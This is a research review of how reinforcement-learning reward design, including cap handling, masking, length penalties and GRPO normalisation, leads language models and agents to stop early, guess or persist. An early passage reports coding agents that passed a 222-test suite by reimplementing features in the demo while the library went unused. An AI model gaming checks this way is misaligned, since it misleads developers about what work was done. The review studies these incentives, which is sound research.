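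The main objection to Fu's account is that it is observational. Fu gives no rates of early stopping, reports no experiment that changes one part of the reward, and calls the cause "still unclear". The agents' reasoning about tests is suggestive, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match its final action neatly. Fu also finds that two things can reduce the problem a lot: better worked examples for the model to imitate, and a crude loop that forces the agent to continue. The agents may therefore have learned where to stop from the examples they imitated before reinforcement learning began.

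Højmark and colleagues' method could test Fu's explanation more directly. Two copies of an agent would learn about their grader from documents. The first would learn that the grader runs a quick check, and the second that it tests every requirement. If beliefs about the grader drive early stopping, the second copy should work longer on the same tasks, but if early stopping is a habit, both should stop at about the same point.

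In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) varied the check itself, but only while the agents were working, not during training. They asked two commercial coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library. A suite of 222 tests scored the result by running a demo application that was supposed to use the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which passed, but could not see the tests' code.

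Eleven of those 12 agents ran the tests, and each passed at least 221 of them. But in seven of the 11 runs, the demo contained its own version of at least one of four main features, while the library's version was unused or missing. These seven agents passed the check without delivering what the developer asked for. In one of these runs, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed.

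In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real libraries but stopped with 148 to 189 of the 222 tests passing. Access to demanding tests thus made agents do more of the tested work, while agents that chose their own checks declared the job finished too soon. One of them considered testing its table in a browser, decided its unit tests were enough, and submitted a library that failed 33 of the hidden tests.

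## How runs that hit a token or turn cap are scored

The four views first differ on how to treat runs that reach a token or turn cap. Such a run usually ends with no answer to grade, so the developer must choose a score for it or leave it out of training. If it scores 0 like any other failure, a model close to the cap gains by answering with whatever it has. A penalty for reaching the cap strengthens that incentive and can make giving up score better than trying. Leaving the run out can instead encourage the model to keep going.

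### Outputs without an ending

Researchers already had to decide how to score capped runs in early training from human feedback. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train GPT-2 to continue and summarise text, with rewards from a model of human preferences. The outputs were short, at 24 tokens when the model continued a book excerpt in a given style.

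In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces later OpenAI work on summarisation, the reward model is trained only on its output at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. Its outputs at other tokens are meaningless and almost always negative. A summary with no EOS token therefore has no valid score, so the training system gives it a fixed −1. The paper calls this the "EOS trick" and credits the procedure to Ziegler and colleagues. It says the OpenAI team behind the summarisation work probably did the same in 2020, because that team's original model always ended its summaries within 48 tokens.

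The trick also discourages long summaries, but −1 is a mild penalty. Human-written summaries score 0 on average, and the lowest validation scores averaged between −5.5 and −3.0 across three sizes of reward model. A model writing a summary that would score −3 would therefore score higher by never ending it.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a much larger penalty, such as −10, which closes most of this gap but makes it riskier to continue. Suppose ending now scores 0, and one more sentence would raise the score to 1 if the summary stays within the cap. With a penalty of −1, the sentence is worth adding if the risk of exceeding the cap is below 50%, but with a penalty of −10, that risk must be below about 9%.

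### One model under four rules

A hypothetical model is 1,000 tokens from its cap on a maths problem, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If it answers now, it has a 0.2 chance of being right. Another 3,000 tokens would raise that to 0.8, but the cap doesn't allow that many. We assume for now that fewer than 3,000 wouldn't help at all.

| Rule for runs that reach the cap | Answer now | Stop without an answer | Run into the cap | What the rule favours |
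|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Guessing |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −1 | Guessing, by a wider margin |
| Mask the run | 0.2 | 0 | No score | Guessing or running on, depending on the baseline |
| Force an answer and grade it | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Guessing and running on equally |

The 0.8 doesn't appear in the table because no scoring rule can reward an answer that the model can't reach before the cap, and only a higher cap would let the model reach it.

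Masking a run that hits the cap has the same effect on the update as giving it a score equal to the baseline, as with discarded tool calls, so its advantage is 0. For example, answering now might have an expected score of 0.2. If the model averages 0.5 on this problem, answering now has an expected advantage of −0.3, so training makes running on more likely. If the model averages only 0.1, answering now has an expected advantage of +0.1, so training makes guessing more likely. Masking therefore favours running on in the attempts that are going worse than usual.

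In practice, the last 1,000 tokens would probably help. If the chance of being right rises steadily, it reaches 0.4 at the cap. The best plan under the first two rules is then to keep working and answer just before the cap, but the model may misjudge how many tokens it has left. If a truncated run scores 0, this plan beats answering now as long as the risk of hitting the cap first is below 50%. With a penalty of 1, the risk must be below about 14%. The penalty therefore makes the model stop further from the cap.

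A penalty for hitting the cap can also make it better to give up at the start. With a penalty of 1, a model that has no useful guess and expects either to solve the problem or to hit the cap scores better on average by giving up if its chance of solving the problem is below 0.5.

Forcing an answer removes the risk of overshooting. The system cuts off the reasoning at the cap and has the model answer from what it has written so far, which in this case is right 40% of the time. Continuing to reason then scores 0.2 higher than answering immediately. For a coding agent, the system can instead run the tests on whatever code exists at the cap. However, training this way doesn't reward the model for finishing in time, so a product that uses the model must also force an answer, or some users will get none.

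### Overlong filtering and soft punishment

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tested both masking and a graduated penalty. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-32B on maths problems with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. By default, a run that reached the cap was penalised. They thought this added noise, because a model can reason soundly and still be penalised for reaching the cap.

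Their first remedy, "overlong filtering", masks truncated runs. The second, "soft overlong punishment", adds a penalty that grows over the last part of the allowed length. With L for the length of the run, the added reward is

- 0, if L is at most 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − L) ÷ 4,096, if L is between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens
- −1, if L is above 20,480 tokens

At 18,432 tokens, for example, the run loses 0.5. The penalty applies to both right and wrong answers, so over its last 4,096 tokens the model faces the same kind of living penalty as the corridor agent. A right answer at the end of the range still scores 0, which is better than the −1 for a short wrong answer, but trying for one can still lower the expected reward. Another 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.244, and being right instead of wrong adds 2, so those tokens must raise the chance of a right answer by more than 12 percentage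 points. In the example where they raise it from 0.2 to 0.4, the model should use them. A model at 16,384 tokens that has no useful guess and needs another 3,000 tokens should give up if its chance of success is below 37%.

The developers added their changes one after another and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 each time:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + overlong filtering | 36% |
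| + more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens | 38% |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + replacing problems whose runs all succeed or all fail | 50% |

Filtering appears to add 6 points, about two problems out of 30, but that is relative to a punitive reward, not a score of 0. Soft punishment was added after other changes, and its gain might differ without them. The developers tracked accuracy and the randomness of the model's choices before and after these changes, neither of which measures whether the model stopped earlier or later.

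It also isn't clear that filtering contributed to the final 50%. *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, by the pseudonymous practitioner kalomaze, quotes the documentation of verl, the training software behind *DAPO*. According to the documentation, most of the experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because the filtering somehow overlapped with the soft punishment.

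kalomaze argues that the two methods don't overlap at all. Soft punishment lowers the reward for long runs, so the model has a reason to avoid them. Masking gives it no such reason. After training, nobody filters the model's outputs before they reach the user, so any habit of running on that training ignored will reappear there. Hard problems also tend to need more reasoning, so a mask on long runs removes evidence mainly from those problems.

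kalomaze criticizes *DAPO* for calculating advantages over the whole group before it masks the long runs. In a group with two right answers, three wrong ones and three truncated runs, where right answers score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25. Before any division by the standard deviation, each right answer therefore gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The advantages of the five runs left after masking add up to +0.75, which slightly reinforces what those runs have in common, including finishing within the cap. If the mean covered only those five runs, it would be 0.4 and their advantages would add up to zero. Two systems that both mask long runs can therefore train a model differently, depending on whether they calculate the mean before or after masking.

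The post's practical evidence is weaker than its argument. In Open-R1, a Hugging Face project that masked overlong runs, rewards rose during training while scores on separate tests fell. Its developers reported that larger batches solved the problem. kalomaze doubts this and suspects the mask caused the drop, but concedes that too many other factors could be responsible to be sure.

### Masking under tight and generous caps

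*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares response lengths. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models often ran past the maximum length on this task. With the other parts of the *DAPO* method in place, overlong filtering led to the longest responses and soft punishment to the shortest. The researchers found neither technique effective. They think responses grew under filtering because masked runs carried no penalty, and that soft punishment left the model too little room to explore.

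The soft punishment in this experiment was unusually severe. The cap was 3,072 tokens and the punishment grew over 2,048 tokens, so if it reached its maximum at the cap, it began at 1,024 tokens, a third of the way to the cap. In *DAPO*, it began four-fifths of the way to the cap. The experiment therefore supports the claim that masking allows long responses more strongly than the claim that a soft punishment always makes a model stop too early.

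Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* that the value of masking depends on the cap. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths in four stages, with caps of about 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. At each stage, they compared masking truncated runs with giving them a negative reward, starting both versions from the same model.

Masking clearly helped at 8K, where about 30% of outputs exceeded the cap at first. It helped less at 16K, made almost no difference at 24K, and did worse than not masking at 32K. Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute this to a change in noise. When the cap is tight, giving truncated runs a negative reward often discourages reasonable work. This happens less often as the cap rises, and the negative reward still teaches the model to be concise.

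They tested both versions from the 32K stage with the original limit and with twice as much room:

| Test | Masked, 32K limit | Negative reward, 32K limit | Masked, 64K limit | Negative reward, 64K limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 48.7% |

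On the two maths tests, the extra tokens removed at least half of the gap. This suggests that the masked version had failed some problems because it ran out of tokens. The maths differences are small, though. Liu, Yang and colleagues put the standard deviation of a single AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points. On the newer coding test, the gap stayed at about 3 points, so running out of tokens can't explain it. If the negative reward had taught the model to quit on hard problems, that version should have done worse than the masked one when both had plenty of tokens, but it didn't.

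Masking doesn't always lengthen responses. During the 8K stage, the average response fell from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 in the first 600 steps. Masking was apparently on, since the researchers carried that version forward. Training could only raise the probability of runs that fit under the cap, which may have been enough to shorten the average.

Accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped from 48.4% to 44.6% during the 8K stage. But the model reached 56.7% after the 16K stage, compared with 51.8% when the researchers skipped the 8K stage. Responses grew again once the cap rose, so training under the tight cap didn't prevent longer and better reasoning later.

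Cursor decided against masking overlong runs. *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that masking brought no benefit in small experiments, and it cites mixed results elsewhere, including a case where masking made outputs grow too quickly. Cursor's model also reaches the limit less often because it can summarise its progress and continue from the summary. One run can contain several such stretches, and the final reward applies to every token the model wrote across them. When a summary drops something important and the task fails, training makes that summary less likely too. An agent that runs low on room in one stretch therefore doesn't have to choose between guessing and failing.

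### Truncation as the whole length penalty

Some developers use the cap to shorten answers. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 0 to any run over a fixed limit, such as 4,000 tokens, and added no other length penalty. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 this way with ordinary GRPO, its answers became shorter, but its accuracy kept falling.

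Liu, Dong and colleagues blame the accuracy loss on the training algorithm rather than the penalty. They made three changes. First, they scaled advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of one group's. Second, they allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, many of which are words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that introduce more reasoning. Third, they replaced problems whose 16 runs all scored the same. At the start, nearly half of all problems were replaced because none of their runs earned any reward. With all three changes, responses became over 70% shorter and accuracy recovered fully.

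Without the third change, responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, half of what the cap allowed. With it, they shortened quickly and then grew again until they used the available budget. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 at either length, so the reward function itself did not favor stopping at 2,000 tokens.

Liu, Dong and colleagues think that easy problems dominated the batches and taught the model to be too brief. The details of this explanation are doubtful, because when every run on a problem succeeds, each run has an advantage of about zero, so the problem can't directly make short answers more likely. Such problems could still do harm by taking places in the batch from harder ones. The length curves are good evidence that a model can stop well short of a cap for reasons unrelated to how runs that reach the cap are scored.

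The researchers also tried a cap that tightens on questions the model already answers reliably and leaves more room for the rest. This shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses by another 11%. In principle, it is a safer way to save tokens because the pressure to guess falls mainly on questions where a quick answer is likely to be right.

### Scoring a truncated run below a wrong answer

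*DLER* gives 0 to both wrong answers and truncated runs. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 to a right answer, 0 to a wrong one and −1 to an overlong run. It scores overlong runs below wrong answers because about 10% of the model's outputs repeated themselves excessively and became abnormally long.

Scoring overlong runs below wrong answers can reward wrong answers. Ignoring a smaller length term in the reward, suppose two of eight runs are right, three are wrong and three are overlong. The mean score is −0.125, so GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.16. If none of the eight is right, five are wrong and three are overlong, each wrong answer gets +0.77. The model then learns to submit any answer to a problem it can't solve. SynPlanResearch-R1 rewards ordinary failures in the same way when void runs score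 −1.

Under this rule, a wrong answer gets the largest boost when no attempt at the problem succeeds. A model may therefore learn to guess early when a problem most requires further search.

Tan and colleagues prevent this by limiting the advantage of a wrong answer to at most 0 and keeping the advantage of every right answer positive. In the group with no right answers, the overlong runs still get −1.29 each, so the model learns to avoid them, but this can make stopping more likely only indirectly. Tan and colleagues report that training accuracy was lower without this correction.

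### Turn caps and training horizons

A cap on turns doesn't limit how much an agent can think before each action, but under a cap on total tokens, more thinking leaves room for fewer tool calls.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) argues that when total tokens are fixed, an agent can gain more from further interaction with its environment than from longer reasoning at each step. For instance, running a program can reveal an error that more reasoning would have missed. A simple way to train for this is to reward only success and allow more turns per run. The paper questions whether that is enough and proposes a curriculum that changes the number of turns allowed as training proceeds. The 8K-to-32K stages in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* apply a similar idea to tokens.

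Training with a fixed turn cap can also make an agent depend on having that many turns. When an agent is far from its cap, outcome-only reward doesn't favor finishing sooner. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on four interactive tasks and then tested them with fewer turns. The tasks were a grid game (FrozenLake), programming (DeepCoder-MT), tool calls (BFCL) and database queries (InterCode-SQL).

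The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Each figure is the share of tasks solved by at least one of eight attempts, first with a quarter of the turns and then with all of them:

| Task and full cap | Before training | Trained with the full cap | Trained with varying caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 turns | 30.3% / 61.6% | 28.7% / 72.4% | 37.6% / 73.5% |
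| DeepCoder-MT, 10 turns | 34.0% / 48.3% | 29.2% / 59.0% | 38.1% / 61.2% |
| BFCL, 24 turns | 3.0% / 26.4% | 2.5% / 30.2% | 8.5% / 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL, 10 turns | 23.1% / 33.5% | 23.1% / 46.0% | 28.9% / 47.5% |

The model trained at the full cap beat the untrained one on every task when given all its turns, but with a quarter of them it did no better on any task and worse on three. The loss was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model on programming, where the quarter-cap score fell from 42.8% to 31.5%. Not every algorithm produces this loss, since training the smaller model with PPO raised its quarter-cap score on FrozenLake from 30.3% to 38.5%.

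Zhu and colleagues traced much of the benefit of training to recovery from mistakes. They compared the trained and untrained models in identical situations partway through FrozenLake and DeepCoder-MT tasks. The trained model chose the better action in fewer than half of these situations, but it did so about two-thirds of the time just after the researchers had inserted an error. After these errors, it completed the programming task in 38.5% of attempts, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model.

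Outcome-only training had therefore made the model better at continuing after something went wrong, which is the opposite of learning to quit. This agrees with Pu and colleagues' claim that models learn to persist from long runs in which they recover. Because continuing uses more turns, the trained model can do worse than the untrained one if a user allows only a few.

The last column of the table comes from BudgetMix, which picks a turn cap for each group of runs at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full cap. The prompt tells the model how many turns it has in total and how many remain, and a run that uses up its turns without finishing scores 0. Averaged over both model sizes and three algorithms, BudgetMix raised test scores by 7.5 points when models had a quarter of the turns and by a little over 1 point when they had all of them. Every model was told its remaining turns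 during testing, so the difference must come from training.

BudgetMix left the reward unchanged, which suggests that a score of 0 at the cap doesn't have to produce a general habit of stopping early. A model that trains under many caps and is shown how much of its budget remains can learn to finish sooner only when the budget is tight. Without that information, it can only estimate how close the cap is, so a habit of stopping early may be its best strategy.

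None of these figures measures how often an agent quit. Under a tight cap, an agent can fail because it submitted too soon or because it was still working when its turns ran out. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to report the share of runs that ended with a stop action at each cap.

A coding agent near its turn cap often has a much lower chance of being right than the maths model's 0.2, because a half-written patch fails the tests. Suppose the agent has two turns left and the fix needs six. If a run that reaches the cap scores 0, the agent scores 0 whether it submits the broken patch or keeps working, so the rule favours neither choice.

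If quitting and hitting the cap would otherwise score the same, a penalty for hitting the cap favours quitting, even when the model still has a small chance of success. Pu and colleagues, for example, scored timeouts at −0.2 in their software-repair training.

Masking capped runs, as *Search More, Think Less* does, favours running on over stopping early if other attempts at the task succeed. Grading the code as it stands at the cap gives 0 for either choice when only a complete fix counts. When each passing test earns partial credit, grading at the cap favours running on if two more turns are more likely to fix a test than to break one.

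## What a model learns when every attempt fails

The four views also differ on what a model learns from hard tasks. With an outcome-only reward, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails. If every run also has a length penalty, the failures get different scores, and GRPO makes the shortest one more likely.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that when rewards are 1 or 0, the update moves the model away from the wrong runs and towards the right ones, with a strength equal to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16, this strength is 0.5 if eight runs are right, 0.24 if one is right and 0 if none are.

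A model can fail every attempt in a group at a task it can sometimes solve. If it has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, it fails four times in a row 41% of the time and 16 times in a row 2.8% of the time. If its chance is 1%, it fails 16 times in a row 85% of the time.

### Small penalties at full strength

Suppose length penalties give four failed runs scores of −0.01, −0.02, −0.03 and −0.04. The mean is −0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.011, so GRPO's advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the penalty were a hundred times smaller, the differences and the standard deviation would both shrink by that factor, and the advantages would stay the same. (This stops being true only when the differences are as small as the tiny constant in the divisor.)

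A lone success among four runs, with no penalty, gets an advantage of +1.73. The fastest of four failures gets about three-quarters as much. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the lone success would get +0.75 and the fastest failure +0.015, one-fiftieth as much.

Dividing by the standard deviation does little harm when rewards are only 1 or 0. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that in mixed groups of eight, the division stays within a factor of 1.51 of multiplying by a constant. Fractional rewards can have a much smaller standard deviation. In the paper, models learn to recommend items, and the reward is the share of people who named each item. An item named by only one of 40 people can get the same advantage as one named by all 40. One such training run diverged, but another, with a different model and a control on length, went normally. The paper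 describes the magnification as a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

Magnification can make GRPO train a model to quit even when the reward favours trying. Suppose quitting scores 0, trying has a penalty of 0.01, and success is worth 1, so the break-even probability of success is 1%. If the model quits in half its runs and GRPO samples four runs per task, the average update makes quitting more likely whenever an attempt has less than about a 39% chance of success. With 16 runs per task, the threshold is about 16%. Both thresholds leave out GRPO's division by length. A smaller penalty would lower the break-even probability but barely change these thresholds, because they come from the groups where no run succeeds.

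*Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Cursor dropped the division because it magnifies small differences. Cursor also rewards coding style and communication, so when every run in a group is equally correct, the division can enlarge differences in those as well as in length. In a group of failed runs, GRPO could therefore reinforce a well-written failure as strongly as it normally reinforces a success.

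### Kimi k1.5's length reward

Moonshot AI's reasoning model Kimi k1.5 used a length reward that treats right and wrong answers differently. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) restates the formula. For a run of length L, in a group whose shortest and longest runs have lengths Lmin and Lmax, it first calculates

b = 0.5 − (L − Lmin) ÷ (Lmax − Lmin)

A right answer gets b, which ranges from +0.5 for the shortest run to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer gets b if b is negative and 0 otherwise. *Not All Tokens Matter* described this reward as penalising only correct answers, but the formula also penalises wrong answers in the longer half of the length range.

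Four wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens would get length rewards of 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5, which average −0.17. The two shorter answers score above that mean, so GRPO would give each an advantage of +0.82 even though their rewards are zero. The third would get 0 and the longest −1.63. The model would learn to keep its wrong answers in the shorter half of the range, but the shortest answer would earn no more than the second shortest.

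Dropping the division by the standard deviation only partly helps, because the length reward formula also rescales lengths. Wrong answers of 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 tokens get the same four rewards as before. A developer can multiply the length reward by a small weight w to limit its effect, but in a group of failures this works only without GRPO's division, which cancels w.

The weight w also determines whether quitting has a higher expected reward than a full attempt. If quitting gives the shortest run in the group and a full attempt the longest, quitting scores 0, a failed attempt −0.5w and a successful one 1 − 0.5w. A full attempt then has the higher expected reward only if its probability of success exceeds 0.5w, which is 50% at full weight.

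*ERR+* (2026) uses the same cut-off at 0 to keep short wrong answers from earning a length bonus. The cut-off has the same weakness here if training then subtracts the group's mean. The length reward in *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) also compares each answer with the shortest and longest in its group, but it is 0 for every wrong answer, so it has no effect when the whole group is wrong.

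Some developers penalise long failures on purpose. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) does so to keep a model from wasting tokens on problems it is too small to solve. This makes sense if the model can't solve them, but a few failed attempts don't prove that it can't.

### A model that stopped reasoning

The closest test comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths with ordinary GRPO, in groups of 16. One version scored each run 1 or 0 for correctness and subtracted 0.3 × (reasoning tokens ÷ 8,192), whether or not the answer was right. The table shows results on MATH500. The last column estimates the average reward from the other two, leaving out a separate reward for correct formatting:

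| Training step | Accuracy | Average tokens | Approximate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 | 0.68 |
| 400 | 86.8% | 3,279 | 0.75 |
| 1,200 | 68.0% | 561 | 0.66 |

The penalty worked well at first, but by the end the model had lost over 20 points of accuracy, and on AIME 2025 it had gone from solving 30% of problems to none. Maximising the reward doesn't seem to fully explain this, because the final model scored lower in the last column than the model at step 400. The estimate is rough because it uses test problems rather than training problems, but it points to the algorithm more than to the length penalty as the cause.

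Lee and colleagues blame the way GRPO handles wrong answers. They describe a steady pressure towards short failures in mixed groups and "explosive" updates when every run fails, because they think the advantage grows without limit as the failures approach equal length. But the advantage is bounded. In a group of 16, it can't exceed 3.87, and in their own example with two runs, both advantages have a size of exactly 1. The real problem is that the push towards shorter failures doesn't weaken as the differences in length shrink. We also can't tell from the experiment how much all-failed groups contributed, because a penalty of up to 0.3 is large enough to matter in mixed groups too.

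Their other results fit the explanation less well. They combined a bonus for short right answers with small length terms for wrong ones, and all three versions collapsed, even at a strength of 0.01. But the formula in the paper gives longer wrong answers a higher score, which should have lengthened them. Either the formula contains a mistake or something else caused those collapses.

Lee and colleagues also trained two versions with a length term only for right answers. One still had 84.4% accuracy at the end, but the other fell to 59.6%, even though its reward did not favour short wrong answers. They suspect that the right answers became too compressed. They also count GRPO-LEAD, which collapsed as well, among the methods that penalise long failures, but according to *GRPO-LEAD* (2025), the method gives every wrong answer −1, whatever its length.

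So a penalty on every run can end in collapse, but rewarding fast failures is only one possible cause. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) also warns that a large fixed penalty on all answers may make a model produce very short, incorrect ones.

### Which remedies remove the payment

One measure of the incentive to fail fast is the advantage of the fastest failure minus that of the slowest. The table shows this difference for the four runs with penalties of 0.01 to 0.04. In the last column, the run with the 0.02 penalty succeeds and the others fail.

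| Method | All four fail | One succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a penalty on every run | 2.68 | 0.07 |
| The same without division by the standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| GRPO without all-right and all-wrong groups | No update | 0.07 |
| Length penalty only on right answers | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness and length standardised separately, with equal weight | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| Length compared only among right answers | 0 | 0 |

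Dropping the division reduces the reward for stopping early to what the developer's penalty specifies, so a large penalty still produces a large reward. It can also weaken useful signals. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call tools, with a reward between −3 and 3 for the right calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for the right format. With ordinary GRPO, 76.3% of outputs had the correct format after training. Without the division, the average over five training runs was 0%, although the model did learn to make better calls.

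*DAPO* discards every group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, and samples more problems until the batch is full. Because this filter looks at correctness rather than total reward, it also removes groups of failures whose length penalties differ, so the model isn't rewarded for the shorter failures in them. The developers added the filter to keep the number of useful problems the same in each batch. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50% with the change, but that experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from fuller batches and how much from removing pressure to fail quickly. The extra sampling added little training time, partly because the model needed fewer training steps.

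When a group contains both right and wrong answers, *DAPO*'s soft overlong punishment still favours short wrong answers over long ones. Suppose one answer is right but uses all 20,480 tokens, one is wrong and shorter than 16,384 tokens, and two are wrong at the full length. Their scores are 0, −1, −2 and −2, so the short wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.30. The filter keeps this group because it contains a right answer.

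### Separate rewards for length and correctness

The method in *GDPO* standardises each reward within its group, adds the results and rescales the sums across the whole batch. Liu and colleagues designed it to preserve differences that GRPO erases. For example, in a group of two runs, GRPO produces the same pair of advantages whether the rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2.

This method alone can still reward a model for failing quickly. If every run in a group fails, the correctness advantages are zero but the length advantages keep their full size. The method gives the developer more control, though, because it applies each reward's weight after standardising. In an all-failed group, a length reward with a weight of 0.1 therefore contributes a tenth as much as it would with a weight of 1, before the batch-wide rescaling. In ordinary GRPO, standardising would cancel the weight.

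Liu and colleagues also compared two length rewards that differ only in how they treat wrong answers. The first gave one point to any answer of at most 4,000 tokens, and the second gave the point only if the answer was also right. A correct answer earned another point in both cases. Under the first reward, a short wrong answer and a long right one both scored one point, so a model that needed more than 4,000 tokens to solve a problem scored no higher for solving it than for giving a short wrong answer.

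They trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with each reward. The table shows accuracy on AIME, with the share of answers over 4,000 tokens in brackets:

| Length reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Any short answer | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Only short right answers | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

Before training, the model scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its answers over the length limit. Removing the reward for short wrong answers raised accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO, but didn't raise it with either method on the easier MATH test. One would expect this pattern if rewarding short wrong answers does the most harm on hard problems. The comparison is also cleaner than most because right answers earned the same rewards in both versions. But Liu and colleagues didn't count how many of the short wrong answers were attempts the model had abandoned.

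Lowering the weight of the first length reward was less effective. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and AIME answers became clearly longer only at 0.25. GRPO's cancellation of weights can't fully explain this, since the same thing happened with GDPO.

### Protecting long successes

Applying a length penalty only to right answers removes the reward for failing quickly, but it can discourage long correct answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, give an example with three right answers and three wrong ones. After the penalty, the right answers get rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong ones get 0. The longest right answer now scores below the group's mean. They calculate that its advantage drops from +1 to −0.17, so training makes that answer less likely even though it is correct.

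This can't happen when only one answer is right, as long as its reward stays positive. With rewards of 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the right answer's advantage to +1.73, compared with +0.15 without the division. The division therefore protects rare successes under a conditional penalty, even though it magnifies the advantage of fast failures under an unconditional one.

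*DRPO* applies its length reward only to right answers. It gives each right answer a positive weight that shrinks with length, and it pushes wrong answers down. With a maximum length of 8,000 tokens and the strongest setting Li and colleagues tried, right answers of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens would have weights of 1.85 and 0.15. The longer answer counts for much less, but training never pushes it down. Length can still affect how strongly the method pushes down each token of a wrong answer, because it averages each answer's log-probability over its tokens.

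The method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average response length on four maths tests from 3,053 tokens to 1,502, with a 2.6% loss in accuracy. A GRPO-like method with a length penalty on correct answers cut it from 2,975 to 1,841, with a 7.1% loss. This supports protecting long correct answers, but it doesn't test the effect of rewarding fast failures, because neither method does that.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, also compare each right answer's length only with those of other right answers, and give wrong answers a length advantage of zero. They multiply the length term by the share of attempts that succeeded. If two of eight attempts are right, the pressure to be brief is a quarter of what it would be if all eight were right.

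They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on AIME 2025:

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Correctness only | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Full method | 26.5% | 9,616 |
| Without scaling by success rate | 21.9% | 8,992 |
| Length compared across the whole group | 25.4% | 11,111 |

Without the scaling, the model scored 4.6 points lower than with the full method, although neither version rewarded fast failures. Pressure to shorten correct answers alone was apparently enough to cut reasoning that hard problems needed. The test has only 30 problems, though each result averages 16 attempts per problem. With a second starting model, the full method scored 29.8%, slightly below the 30.8% from training on correctness alone.

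Other methods also relax the penalty on hard tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes GRPO-λ, which applies a length penalty only to the groups with the highest success rates, so an all-failed group would normally escape it. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) proposes using either no length penalty on hard questions or *DAPO*'s length penalty. But on moderately difficult questions, it penalises long wrong answers when at least half the attempts fail, so a short wrong answer still scores better than a long one.

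## Experiments that change the price of stopping

The break-even inequality implies that if two training runs differ only in the reward for stopping, the run with the higher reward should produce a model that stops sooner. A developer can test this directly, but few experiments come close to this design, and their results only partly match the prediction.

### A bonus for declaring an image finished

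In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL to repair its own pictures. BAGEL is an open model that can interpret and generate images. After each image, the model writes an assessment and chooses either DONE or EDIT, adding an instruction for the next version if it chooses EDIT. It can make at most three edits. During training, a separate program checks whether each image matches the request.

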